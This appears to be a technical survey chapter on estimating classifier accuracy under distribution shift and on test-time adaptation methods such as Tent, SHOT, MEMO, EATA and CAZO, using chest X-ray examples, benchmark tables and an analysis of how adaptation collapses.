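*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, which trains a small network to predict a model's accuracy from three measures of the distance between the model's internal outputs on its training data and on the new data. The network's training examples come from reference models, each tested on many labelled datasets with different shifts. The researchers made these datasets largely by machine, for instance by editing the lighting, background or weather in photographs, at an estimated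 cost of $946.

The same distance can reduce one model's accuracy more than another's. MetaEvaluator therefore takes an extra input, a short list of numbers specific to each model, called a context vector. For a new model, it adjusts only this vector, using labelled reference datasets, and then estimates accuracy on the unlabelled target. This takes one to two minutes per model, after about three hours of preparation.

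| Models tested | MetaEvaluator | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Five models that turn questions into database queries | 3.7 | 17.7 |
| Five language models, text output only | 4.7 | 17.9 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in points. For models that return only text, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the distances came from a separate text encoder. Averaging the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave an error of about 10 points for image classifiers, so the learned evaluator's performance did not come only from looking up similar cases.

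The comparison with average thresholded confidence is less informative because that method did far better in most of its original tests and was designed for classification, not for writing database queries. MetaEvaluator also must run the new model on many labelled datasets, and it assumes that the relation between distance and accuracy on those datasets will hold for the target. A hospital would need labelled X-rays from many other hospitals, or realistic imitations of them.

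### Six chest X-ray models

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, August 2026) tests a method for choosing among pretrained models at a new hospital. The method builds on SUDO, a framework for judging a clinical model by how well it separates the classes in unlabelled data.

For each candidate, the method sorts the target images by predicted probability of pneumonia and splits them into equal groups. It labels every image in a group healthy, adds known pneumonia cases from the source, and trains a simple classifier. It then labels the same group sick, adds known healthy cases, and trains another. It tests both classifiers on held-out source images. If the group is almost entirely healthy, the first classifier learns a real difference between sick and healthy, while the second does badly because nearly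 all the images in both its classes are healthy. If the group contains a mixture of sick and healthy images, the two do about equally well. The difference between their AUCs, called the pseudo-label discrepancy, indicates how pure the group is. The final score combines the sizes of these differences over all the groups.

The study used six models, five medical and one general-purpose. The labelled data came from three collections (MIMIC-CXR, NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert), and the target was a fourth, PadChest, which none of the models had seen in pretraining. When the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's features, the score's rank correlation with true target AUC was 0.943 in all three shifts, which for six models means that one pair of adjacent models was in the wrong order. Ranking by source AUC gave correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. When they used the models without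 training a classifier, the score's correlation ranged from 0.714 to 0.943, and source AUC ranked the models better in two of the three shifts.

The score had a clearer advantage when few labelled source images were available for testing. With 100 held-out NIH images, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUC. With 50 MIMIC-CXR images, the correlations were 0.683 and 0.605. But the classifiers were still trained on the full source training set, so these tests don't cover the case where labels are scarce overall.

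Larrea and colleagues also made the task easier by sampling the target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source, a step that requires target labels. They say that the method doesn't depend on this step, but their results don't show how well it works when the rate of pneumonia differs between hospitals, as it often does. They also tested only one disease and one target collection.

Even if the score ranked models perfectly, it couldn't be used to answer the 88% question, because it doesn't estimate accuracy or AUC. It also doesn't depend on the direction of each difference, so a model that always swapped sick and healthy could score as well as a correct one. A developer could catch this by checking the signs of the differences before combining them.

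### Changed populations and faulty records

Recent papers on reweighting source data report sizeable gains. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), for example, estimates target error 30% to 70% better than earlier methods by weighting the source data to match selected statistics of the target while staying close to the original source distribution. But apparent changes in a population sometimes come from faulty records.

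Suppose 70% of the second hospital's patients are over 65, but a software fault loses the ages of half of them and fills in 50. The records show only 35% over 65. If A uses only the image, its true error is still 15.5%, as in the earlier age example, but weighting by recorded age gives an estimate of 10.25%.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in October with a model that predicts which users will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros, but only the first makes them more likely to leave. The table shows errors in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of predicted leavers who do leave. Optimal transport (last column) pairs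 target records with source records and assumes that the shift changed the recorded values but not the outcomes.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption about the cause is right. When both causes are present, both do worse than assuming nothing has changed.

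The proposed method identifies the cause of a fault from the system's logs, such as a record of which database lookups failed. It reproduces the fault in labelled source data, for example by deleting the same share of age values. It then weights the source records to match the target population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, and measures the model's performance on the weighted records. Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much repairing that fault would improve performance.

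The researchers added simulated faults to 15 real datasets. On the 12 from the TableShift benchmark, when values were missing, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 3.4 for assuming no change and 5.8 for optimal transport. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change gave a more accurate estimate of F1 on loan defaults with missing values.

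In most of the experiments, the method was given the exact faults that had occurred. Its errors were larger when several faults occurred together and it was given only some of them. It can also miss changes in the population that the unaffected variables don't capture. In a twelve-week trial on the music data, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled.

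## How models are adapted at test time

If the second hospital estimates that classifier A is right on fewer than 88% of its X-rays, it doesn't have to reject A. It can let A adjust to the new images while classifying them. Most methods of test-time adaptation use the same loop. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, perhaps 64 of them, and the model predicts a class for each. A program then computes a substitute objective $L$, which needs no labels but should fall as accuracy rises. The mean entropy of the predictions is a common choice. The program works out how $L$ changes with each adjustable parameter, and moves those parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it:

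$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The updated model then processes the next batch. The model usually predicts on a batch before updating, so each batch benefits only from updates on earlier batches, unless the program runs the model on it again after the update.

In online adaptation, parameter changes carry over from one batch to the next, so the model can learn from the whole stream. This assumes that later inputs have shifted much as earlier ones did, and harmful changes carry over too. In episodic adaptation, the program restores the original parameters after every batch or image. A bad update then can't affect the next patient, but the model can learn only from the current batch or image.

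Benchmarks often mix the two modes by adapting the model online within one type of image corruption and resetting it when the type changes. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, CAZO, reached 69.0% accuracy with these resets and 65.3% without them. Resetting this way requires knowing when conditions change. A hospital knows when it replaces a scanner, but the operator of an outdoor camera may not know when fog sets in.

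### Recomputed normalisation statistics

The simplest method changes no trained weights and has no objective. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each channel (one of the features that a layer computes) on a standard scale:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Training fixes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally come from the training data, so they are wrong for a hospital whose images are all darker or blurrier. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replace them with a mixture of source and target statistics:

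$$\mu=(1-a)\,\mu_S+a\,\mu_T,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-a)\,\sigma_S^2+a\,\sigma_T^2,\qquad a=\frac{n}{n+N}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of target images in the batch, and $N$ is a hyperparameter that sets how many images the source statistics count for. If a channel averages 2 in the source and 5 over a batch of eight images, then $N=16$ gives a mean of 3.

On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, this raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight, and to 50.7% when the statistics came from all the images with the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ by measuring accuracy on labelled images from the benchmark's four holdout corruption types, which are separate from its 15 test types.

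The method assumes that the shift mostly changes the means and variances of the features, and does so in the same way for every image in a batch. When the corruptions were shuffled together, the method reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The gain also disappeared for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

### Entropy minimisation

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the normalization mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from each batch, then adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to lower the mean entropy of the predictions. The scale and shift make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

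Take one X-ray to which the model gives a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of being healthy. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single number, the log-odds $z=\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 0.847 here. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)=-0.847\times0.21=-0.178.$$

A step with $\eta=1$ therefore raises $z$ to 1.025 and the probability of pneumonia to 73.6%. The entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.58. If the model had started at 30% for pneumonia, the same step would have raised "healthy" to 73.6%. The formula doesn't use the true diagnosis, so the update always favours the class that the model considers more likely. The update is largest when that class has a probability of about 82%, and shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 50% or 100%.

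For one image in isolation, this can only make the model more confident in its existing answer. Wang and colleagues note that a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the leading class. Tent can change answers because all the images in a batch share $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose a second X-ray has a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the only adjustable parameter is a shift $b$ added to the log-odds of both. The first image alone would raise $b$ by 0.178 and the second alone would lower it by 0.097. Averaging the two raises $b$ by 0.04, so the more confident first image moves the second towards pneumonia, from 40% to 41.0%, while its own probability rises to 70.8%.

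Tent's entropy minimization helps if confident predictions are mostly right and the uncertain images have been distorted in the same way as the confident ones. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error on corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalization statistics alone. It brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the re-collected photograph sets, where the shift is not a visible distortion.

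"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" took most of its settings from the training of the source model. It reduced the batch size to save memory and lowered the learning rate by the same factor, using batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model in its tests.

### Pseudo-labels and a diversity term

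A pseudo-label turns the model's leading class $i$ into a training target. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compare several versions, in which a teacher model supplies labels and a student model learns from them. The teacher is an earlier copy of the student. With hard labels, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log p_i(x),$$

and for the 70% X-ray its slope is $-0.30$. That is a stronger push in the same direction than entropy minimisation gives, so a wrong label also does more damage. Developers can discard images below a confidence threshold, at the cost of having fewer to learn from.

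Rusak and colleagues instead use a loss that tolerates some wrong labels,

$$\ell=\frac{1-p_i(x)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le1.$$

This version multiplies the previous gradient by $p_i(x)^q$. With $q=0.5$, an image keeps 84% of its influence if its top class has a predicted probability of 70%, and 45% if that probability is 20%. This version did better than entropy minimisation on ImageNet-sized data and worse on small datasets, usually by about a point. The researchers chose the loss, learning rate and stopping point using the four labelled held-out corruptions in ImageNet-C, or their counterparts for small images, and kept those settings on other datasets.

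SHOT, which *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced, combines pseudo-labels with the two parts of InfoMax. It freezes the network's final classifier and trains the layers that compute the features, so that target images produce features the old classifier can use. The objective is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)-H(\bar p)+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_i-\log p_{i,\hat y_i},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction, $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of image $i$ and $\kappa$ is a weight. To find the pseudo-labels, SHOT computes a centre for each class by averaging the images' features, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and gives each image the label of the nearest centre. An image that the classifier gets wrong can therefore receive a right label if it lies among correctly classified images.

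The diversity term $-H(\bar p)$ counteracts the drift in the example with two X-rays. Their average chance of pneumonia is 55%, so the term's gradient pushes $b$ down by 0.045, slightly more than the 0.040 by which the entropy gradient pushes it up. As with InfoMax, this correction is right only if the classes are about equally common.

SHOT makes repeated passes over a stored target set, though later methods that adapt during use also use its objective. Wang and colleagues point out that SHOT needs more tuning than Tent because it has several losses and makes several passes. The user has to set $\kappa$, the learning rate and the number of passes.

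### Learning from a single input

A hospital may need an answer for one patient before the next X-ray arrives. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) addresses this by giving the model a second task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far the program has rotated an image.

The network has shared layers $\theta_e$ that feed two separate parts, $\theta_m$ for the main task and $\theta_a$ for the auxiliary one. Source training minimises both losses together:

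$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_a}\;L_{\text{main}}(\theta_e,\theta_m)+L_{\text{aux}}(\theta_e,\theta_a).$$

When a new image $x$ arrives, the program rotates it, updates the shared layers to predict the rotation better, and only then classifies the image:

$$\theta_e\leftarrow\theta_e-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_e}L_{\text{aux}}(x;\theta_e,\theta_a).$$

The hope is that features that help the network predict the orientation of a blurred chest image also help it predict the diagnosis. The task must suit the target data. Predicting rotation would teach the network little about microscope images of tissue, which have no top or bottom as chest images do. Developers must choose the task, the point where the network splits, the learning rate and the number of steps before source training. They can't apply the method to a finished classifier that lacks a branch for the extra task. The online version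 also assumes that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly.

*MEMO* (2021) works with an ordinary trained classifier. It makes $B$ altered copies of one image, for instance by cropping it or changing its contrast, and minimises the entropy of their average prediction:

$$L(x)=H\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(\tilde x_b)\Big).$$

Suppose the model gives one copy a 99% chance of pneumonia and another 1%. Each prediction has low entropy, so Tent's objective would change them little. Their average is 50%, which has the highest possible entropy. MEMO minimizes the entropy of this average, which favours predictions that agree as well as being confident. SHOT instead raises the entropy of its average, because it averages over different patients, who should get different labels, rather than over copies of one patient, who should get one label.

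MEMO updates all the model's parameters, classifies the original image and then restores the old parameters. It assumes that the alterations leave the diagnosis unchanged, which would be false if cropping removed the corner of a lung that contains the only shadow. Its settings are the kinds of alteration, the number of copies, the learning rate and the number of steps. Rusak and colleagues note that methods that learn from many images, such as Tent, outperform MEMO when many images are available.

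### Changing only the output or the classifier

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, found that existing methods sometimes failed badly when their hyperparameters had been chosen for a different scenario. Their own method, LAME, leaves the network alone and corrects only its predictions for the current batch. It looks for new predictions $r_i$ that stay close to the original ones, $p_i$, while similar images get similar labels:

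$$\min_{r}\;\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(r_i\,\|\,p_i)-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,r_i^\top r_j.$$

The first term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) penalises changes to the original predictions. The weight $w_{ij}$ is high when the network's features for images $i$ and $j$ are similar. The program solves this by repeating the update

$$r_{ic}\;\propto\;p_{ic}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_{jc}\Big)$$

until the objective hardly changes. For example, take an X-ray with a 45% chance of pneumonia and three neighbours with 90% each. If each neighbour has a weight of one third, the first update raises the X-ray's chance to 65%.

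LAME needs no learning rate, but the user must choose a similarity measure and the number of neighbours. It assumes that neighbours usually share a label, which is most plausible when several images of the same class arrive together, as in video. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 54.1%. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, so a small batch may contain few images of any one class.

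T3A, which Iwasawa and Matsuo proposed in 2021, replaces the final classifier while keeping the features fixed. For each class, it stores the classifier's original weights and the features of the target images assigned to that class with the lowest entropy. It averages these into a prototype, then assigns each new image to the class whose prototype best matches its features. The main hyperparameter is how many images to store per class. If the second hospital's scanner shifts all the pneumonia images slightly in feature space, the pneumonia prototype can shift with them. T3A can't help if the images of sick and healthy patients overlap in that space.

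### Filtering, resets and a slow teacher

Methods that update weights online can reinforce their own mistakes, and several later designs try to limit this. EATA (2022) keeps Tent's entropy objective but skips images with entropy above a threshold $E_0$, because their leading class is often wrong. It also skips redundant images, whose predictions closely resemble a moving average $m$ of recent predictions. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this resemblance by the cosine between the two. After a long run of healthy patients, another image confidently classified as healthy is therefore skipped, so it doesn't push the model further towards that class.

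EATA also penalises changes to important weights:

$$L=\sum_{\substack{x:\;H(p(x))<E_0\\ \cos(p(x),\,m)<\epsilon}}v(x)\,H(p(x))+\kappa\sum_j\omega_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{0})^2.$$

Here $v(x)$ gives more influence to confident images, $\theta_j^0$ is the original value of weight $j$, and $\omega_j$ estimates how strongly the model's behaviour on source data depends on that weight. Computing $\omega_j$ requires some source images, but a hospital that has none can use ETA, a variant without the penalty. Rusak and colleagues object that the entropy threshold and the penalty weight are two more hyperparameters to tune.

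SAR, from 2023, uses a threshold of 40% of the maximum entropy. With two classes this admits only predictions that are at least 92% confident, so the 70% X-ray would play no part. SAR then looks for parameters around which the entropy is low everywhere, not just at one point:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;H(\theta+\delta).$$

In each step, SAR first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then applies it to the original parameters. This is meant to lead the model to a flat region of the entropy surface, where one noisy update does less harm. SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the source model when this average falls too low, since a collapsed model makes near-certain predictions on almost any input. It was designed for small batches, mixed shifts and unbalanced classes, and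 is better suited to networks whose normalisation doesn't depend on the batch.

CoTTA, also from 2022, was designed for a target that keeps changing. It maintains two copies of the network. The student learns from pseudo-labels, and the teacher that supplies them follows the student slowly:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{student}}.$$

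With $\alpha=0.999$, the teacher's weights move only a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each step, so a few bad batches barely affect the labels. When the model seems unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered copies. After each update, the program also resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values. If that share is 1%, a given weight has a 37% chance of going 100 steps without being reset. The student can thus keep adapting without losing all its source knowledge. The method requires extra computation and adds two hyperparameters, $\alpha$ and the reset share. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) compares this approach with ROID, which continually averages the current weights with the source weights, so every weight moves part of the way back.

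### Designs from 2026

Researchers have since expanded the options for what to adapt. Niu and colleagues list prompts, small added modules called adapters, and the inputs themselves. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) replaces a single adapted model with an average over several plausible ones, weighted by their uncertainty. Other designs from 2026 change the method for identifying reliable images.

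DualTTA, which Nguyen and colleagues published in April, starts from the problem that low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer. In their tests, only 60% to 70% of the images that an earlier filtering method selected had correct predictions. DualTTA makes two altered versions of each image. For one, it cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which should destroy the object. For the other, it randomly changes the mean and spread of the features in an early layer, which should alter only the style. It then measures how much probability the originally predicted class $k$ loses:

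$$d_{\text{shuffle}}=p_k(x)-p_k(x_{\text{shuffle}}),\qquad d_{\text{style}}=p_k(x)-p_k(x_{\text{style}}).$$

If $d_{\text{shuffle}}>0.4$ and $d_{\text{style}}<0.7$, the prediction probably depends on the object, and DualTTA lowers its entropy. If both inequalities are reversed, the prediction probably depends on style, and DualTTA raises its entropy. It leaves out all other images. The loss, omitting the weights for individual images, is

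$$L=\sum_{\text{likely right}}H(p(x))-\lambda\sum_{\text{likely wrong}}H(p(x)).$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to an image showing a dog. If shuffling cuts this to 30% and a change of style cuts it to 80%, the update raises the model's confidence. If shuffling only cuts it to 85% but a change of style cuts it to 10%, the update lowers the model's confidence, which entropy minimisation alone would never do. On 50,000 noisy photographs, 71% of the predictions classed as "likely right" were right, and 82% of those classed as "likely wrong" were wrong.

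The rule assumes that the arrangement of parts identifies the class and that the shift affects style. This assumption fits images of dogs better than some X-rays, where a diffuse haze across the lungs would still be visible after shuffling. Nguyen and colleagues used the same thresholds and $\lambda=0.5$ on all datasets, after checking how different thresholds affected benchmark accuracy. Removing the second term lowered accuracy on their version of Colored MNIST from 82.1% to 80.7%, so most of the gain there came from better selection of images.

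In June, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DOME*, proposed telling the model what kind of shift each image has undergone. A separate network, built on CLIP and trained on images labelled by domain ("sketch", "motion blur") instead of by object, summarises the style of each image. An adapter turns the summary into a scale $g$ and shift $b$ for the classifier's features, $x\leftarrow x(1+g)+b$. During use, only the adapter and the classifier's normalisation parameters change. The objective is the first two terms of SHOT's, with weights:

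$$L=1.4\cdot\frac1n\sum_iH(p_i)-0.8\,H(\bar p).$$

Xu and colleagues give no reason for the values 1.4 and 0.8. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, the objective alone raised accuracy from 59.2% to 62.9%, and adding the domain network raised it to 68.7%. The domain network had trained on the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, though not on the same corrupted images, and on five of ImageNet-R's styles. On infographics, a style absent from its training, the gain over a fine-tuned classifier was 1.1 points. The method therefore works best when the domain network has trained on shifts similar to the target's.

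*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEGA, a method that adapts a model to images arriving one at a time and resets it without a fixed schedule. SEGA erases about 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the prediction's entropy changes each time. Large changes suggest a fragile prediction. SEGA skips the least sensitive fifth of the images, since the model has little to learn from them, and trains the model on the rest to give confident and matching predictions for the whole and erased versions. It restores the source model when the running average of sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. Doloriel and colleagues say they observed a link between sensitivity and collapse but have not proven it. They tuned the settings on ImageNet-C and kept them for the other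 datasets, all of which also use synthetic corruptions.

### Adapting without backpropagation

Most of these methods calculate gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and has to store its intermediate results. This takes more memory than a phone or a camera may have. Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient by running the network forwards with slightly different parameters:

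$$\hat\nabla L(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon u_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon u_i)}{2\epsilon}\,u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions. For the 70% X-ray, raising the log-odds by 0.1 gives an entropy of 0.592 and lowering them by 0.1 gives 0.628, so the estimated slope is $-0.18$, as before. With thousands of parameters, random directions make the estimate very noisy. CAZO, published in August, reduces the noise by adjusting only a small adapter and by taking smaller trial steps in directions where it estimates that the loss curves sharply.

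Zhang and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-C using the same vision transformer, which they reset for each corruption. The time and memory figures are for 50,000 images. FOA, another method without backpropagation, tests a population of prompts and repeatedly improves the best ones.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Backpropagation | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
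| No adaptation | 1 | No | 55.5% | 93 | 1,543 |
| T3A | 1 | No | 56.9% | 176 | 1,853 |
| Tent | 1 | Yes | 59.8% | 210 | 6,404 |
| CoTTA | 3 or 35 | Yes | 61.9% | 961 | 17,773 |
| SAR | 1 or 2 | Yes | 62.7% | 246 | 6,405 |
| EATA | 1 | Yes | 66.8% | 346 | 6,696 |
| FOA | 28 | No | 65.8% | 2,885 | 1,553 |
| CAZO, $k=2$ | 4 | No | 65.2% | 417 | 1,693 |
| CAZO, $k=20$ | 40 | No | 69.0% | 3,127 | 1,695 |

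CAZO saves memory but takes far longer to reach its best accuracy. Like Tent's, its objective penalises entropy, but it also penalises differences between the target's feature statistics and those of clean images, so someone has to record the clean-image statistics before deployment. Zhang and colleagues chose the adapter's position and size and the number of directions using accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, which gives CAZO an advantage in this comparison that a hospital without labels couldn't reproduce.

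## How test-time adaptation fails

A model that adapts during use learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones. If early mistakes push its parameters in a consistent direction, the updated model makes more mistakes of the same kind and then learns from those. If this continues, the model collapses and gives nearly every input the same few labels.

### A feedback loop in four X-rays

Suppose a batch contains images of two healthy and two sick patients, and the second hospital's darker images make all four look healthier to the model. The program lowers the mean entropy by adjusting one number, $b$, which is added to the log-odds of every image. The learning rate is 1 and, for simplicity, the program processes the same batch repeatedly.

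| Patient | Chance of pneumonia at the start | After five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Two healthy patients | 10% each | 6% each |
| First sick patient | 45% | 33% |
| Second sick patient | 60% | 47% |

At the start, the model classifies three of the four patients correctly. After five updates, it classifies all of them as healthy. The first update lowers $b$ by 0.087 and the fifth by 0.117, so the drift speeds up. Before averaging, the misclassified image's pull towards "healthy" grows from 0.050 to 0.136, while the opposing pull of the last correctly classified sick patient shrinks from 0.097 to 0.003. With a learning rate of 2, the model reaches the same result in three updates.

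Once every image in a batch has the same leading class, no image pushes the model away from that class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that the mean entropy $L$ then sets a lower limit on the class's average probability. A simple limit of this kind is $e^{-L}$, so if adaptation reduces the mean entropy to 0.1, the class's average probability must be at least 90%.

Adaptation is risky mainly when the model already favours some classes, because errors spread evenly across classes mostly cancel out. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of images that a network assigned to one class before and after entropy minimisation. The first two rows of the table are for a network trained to detect tumour tissue in images from one hospital and then adapted to images from two others.

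| Target | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

One explanation for why test-time adaptation fails is that the shift moves the features of some classes across the fixed decision boundary, where they merge with another class. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group instead of separating it. A hospital can see that its model calls 85% of images normal, but without labels it can't tell whether the model is wrong or most of its patients are healthy.

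### Why entropy minimisation helps at first

The usual justification for entropy minimisation is that confident predictions tend to be right. Press et al. (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing every image the model initially classified correctly, then adapting the model with Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points. The images all had the same kind of noise, so even misclassified ones probably helped the model correct for it.

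When Tent ran for 50,000 steps, the network's features formed tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. At first the clusters stayed near the average features of the training classes, which the classifier can recognise. Later they drifted away, and the farther they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). The entropy objective rewards tight clusters wherever they are, so it doesn't indicate when to stop adapting.

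### Learning rate and number of steps

The point at which adaptation starts to harm accuracy depends on the settings. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that runs many adaptation methods under common conditions. The table shows Tent's accuracy in percent on noisy CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, for different learning rates and numbers of update steps per batch.

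| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 19.4 |

Accuracy ranges from 73.7% to 14.5%, which is not far above guessing. The effects of the learning rate and the number of steps compound, because raising either moves the parameters farther. With one step, 0.005 is the best of these learning rates, but with five steps its accuracy is 40 points lower than that of 0.001. SHOT is just as sensitive, ranging from 74.1% to 9.7%, and its best learning rate is the lowest in the grid.

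### Why the best model for one batch can harm the next

Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to show how strongly batches depend on each other in online adaptation. For each batch, they tried up to 50 update steps, kept the version of the model that was most accurate on that batch, and started the next batch from it. They could also keep the model unchanged, so this selection could never do worse on any single batch than not updating.

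With SHOT, accuracy rose for the first several batches and then quickly dropped. The same problem was reported for Tent and for NOTE, a method designed for streams in which similar images arrive together.

Choosing the setting that gives the best accuracy on each batch is greedy because it ignores later batches. If 55 of the 64 patients in a batch happen to be healthy, a model that predicts "healthy" too often may score best on that batch. The next batch then starts from this model, even if its mix of patients is different. A setting therefore has to suit the whole stream, and accuracy on the current batch is a poor guide to whether it will, even when true labels are available. Penalties that keep the weights near their original values reduced the problem somewhat, but results were also sensitive to the penalties' own settings.

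Zhao and colleagues therefore used two other forms of oracle selection for their main comparison. They chose the best number of steps for each batch in episodic adaptation, and combined the oracle with a search over learning rates and step limits in online adaptation. Both give optimistic estimates of what a user without labels could achieve.

### Results by kind of shift

The table gives error rates in percent from TTAB. The Waterbirds figures are for the combination of bird and background with the most errors.

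| Test data | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent, online | SHOT, online | T3A | MEMO, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, corrupted images | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR100-C, corrupted images | 68.7 | 56.5 | 49.9 | 46.8 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| PACS, new visual styles | 39.5 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
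| Office-Home, new visual styles | 39.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR10.1, re-collected images | 12.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, strong label shift | 7.8 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 39.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR10-C, similar images in sequence | 44.3 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 12.7 |
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 85.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Waterbirds, misleading backgrounds | 29.1 | 38.1 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

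Corrupted images fit the assumption behind these methods because noise or blur changes the network's features in much the same way in every image. Together, recomputed statistics and Tent's updates halve the error on CIFAR10-C.

The re-collected photographs in CIFAR10.1 share no such distortion. The source statistics already fitted them fairly well, so replacing those statistics with estimates from one small batch mostly added noise. That step alone raised the error from 12.8% to 19.0%, and Tent's entropy minimisation then lowered it by only about one percentage point.

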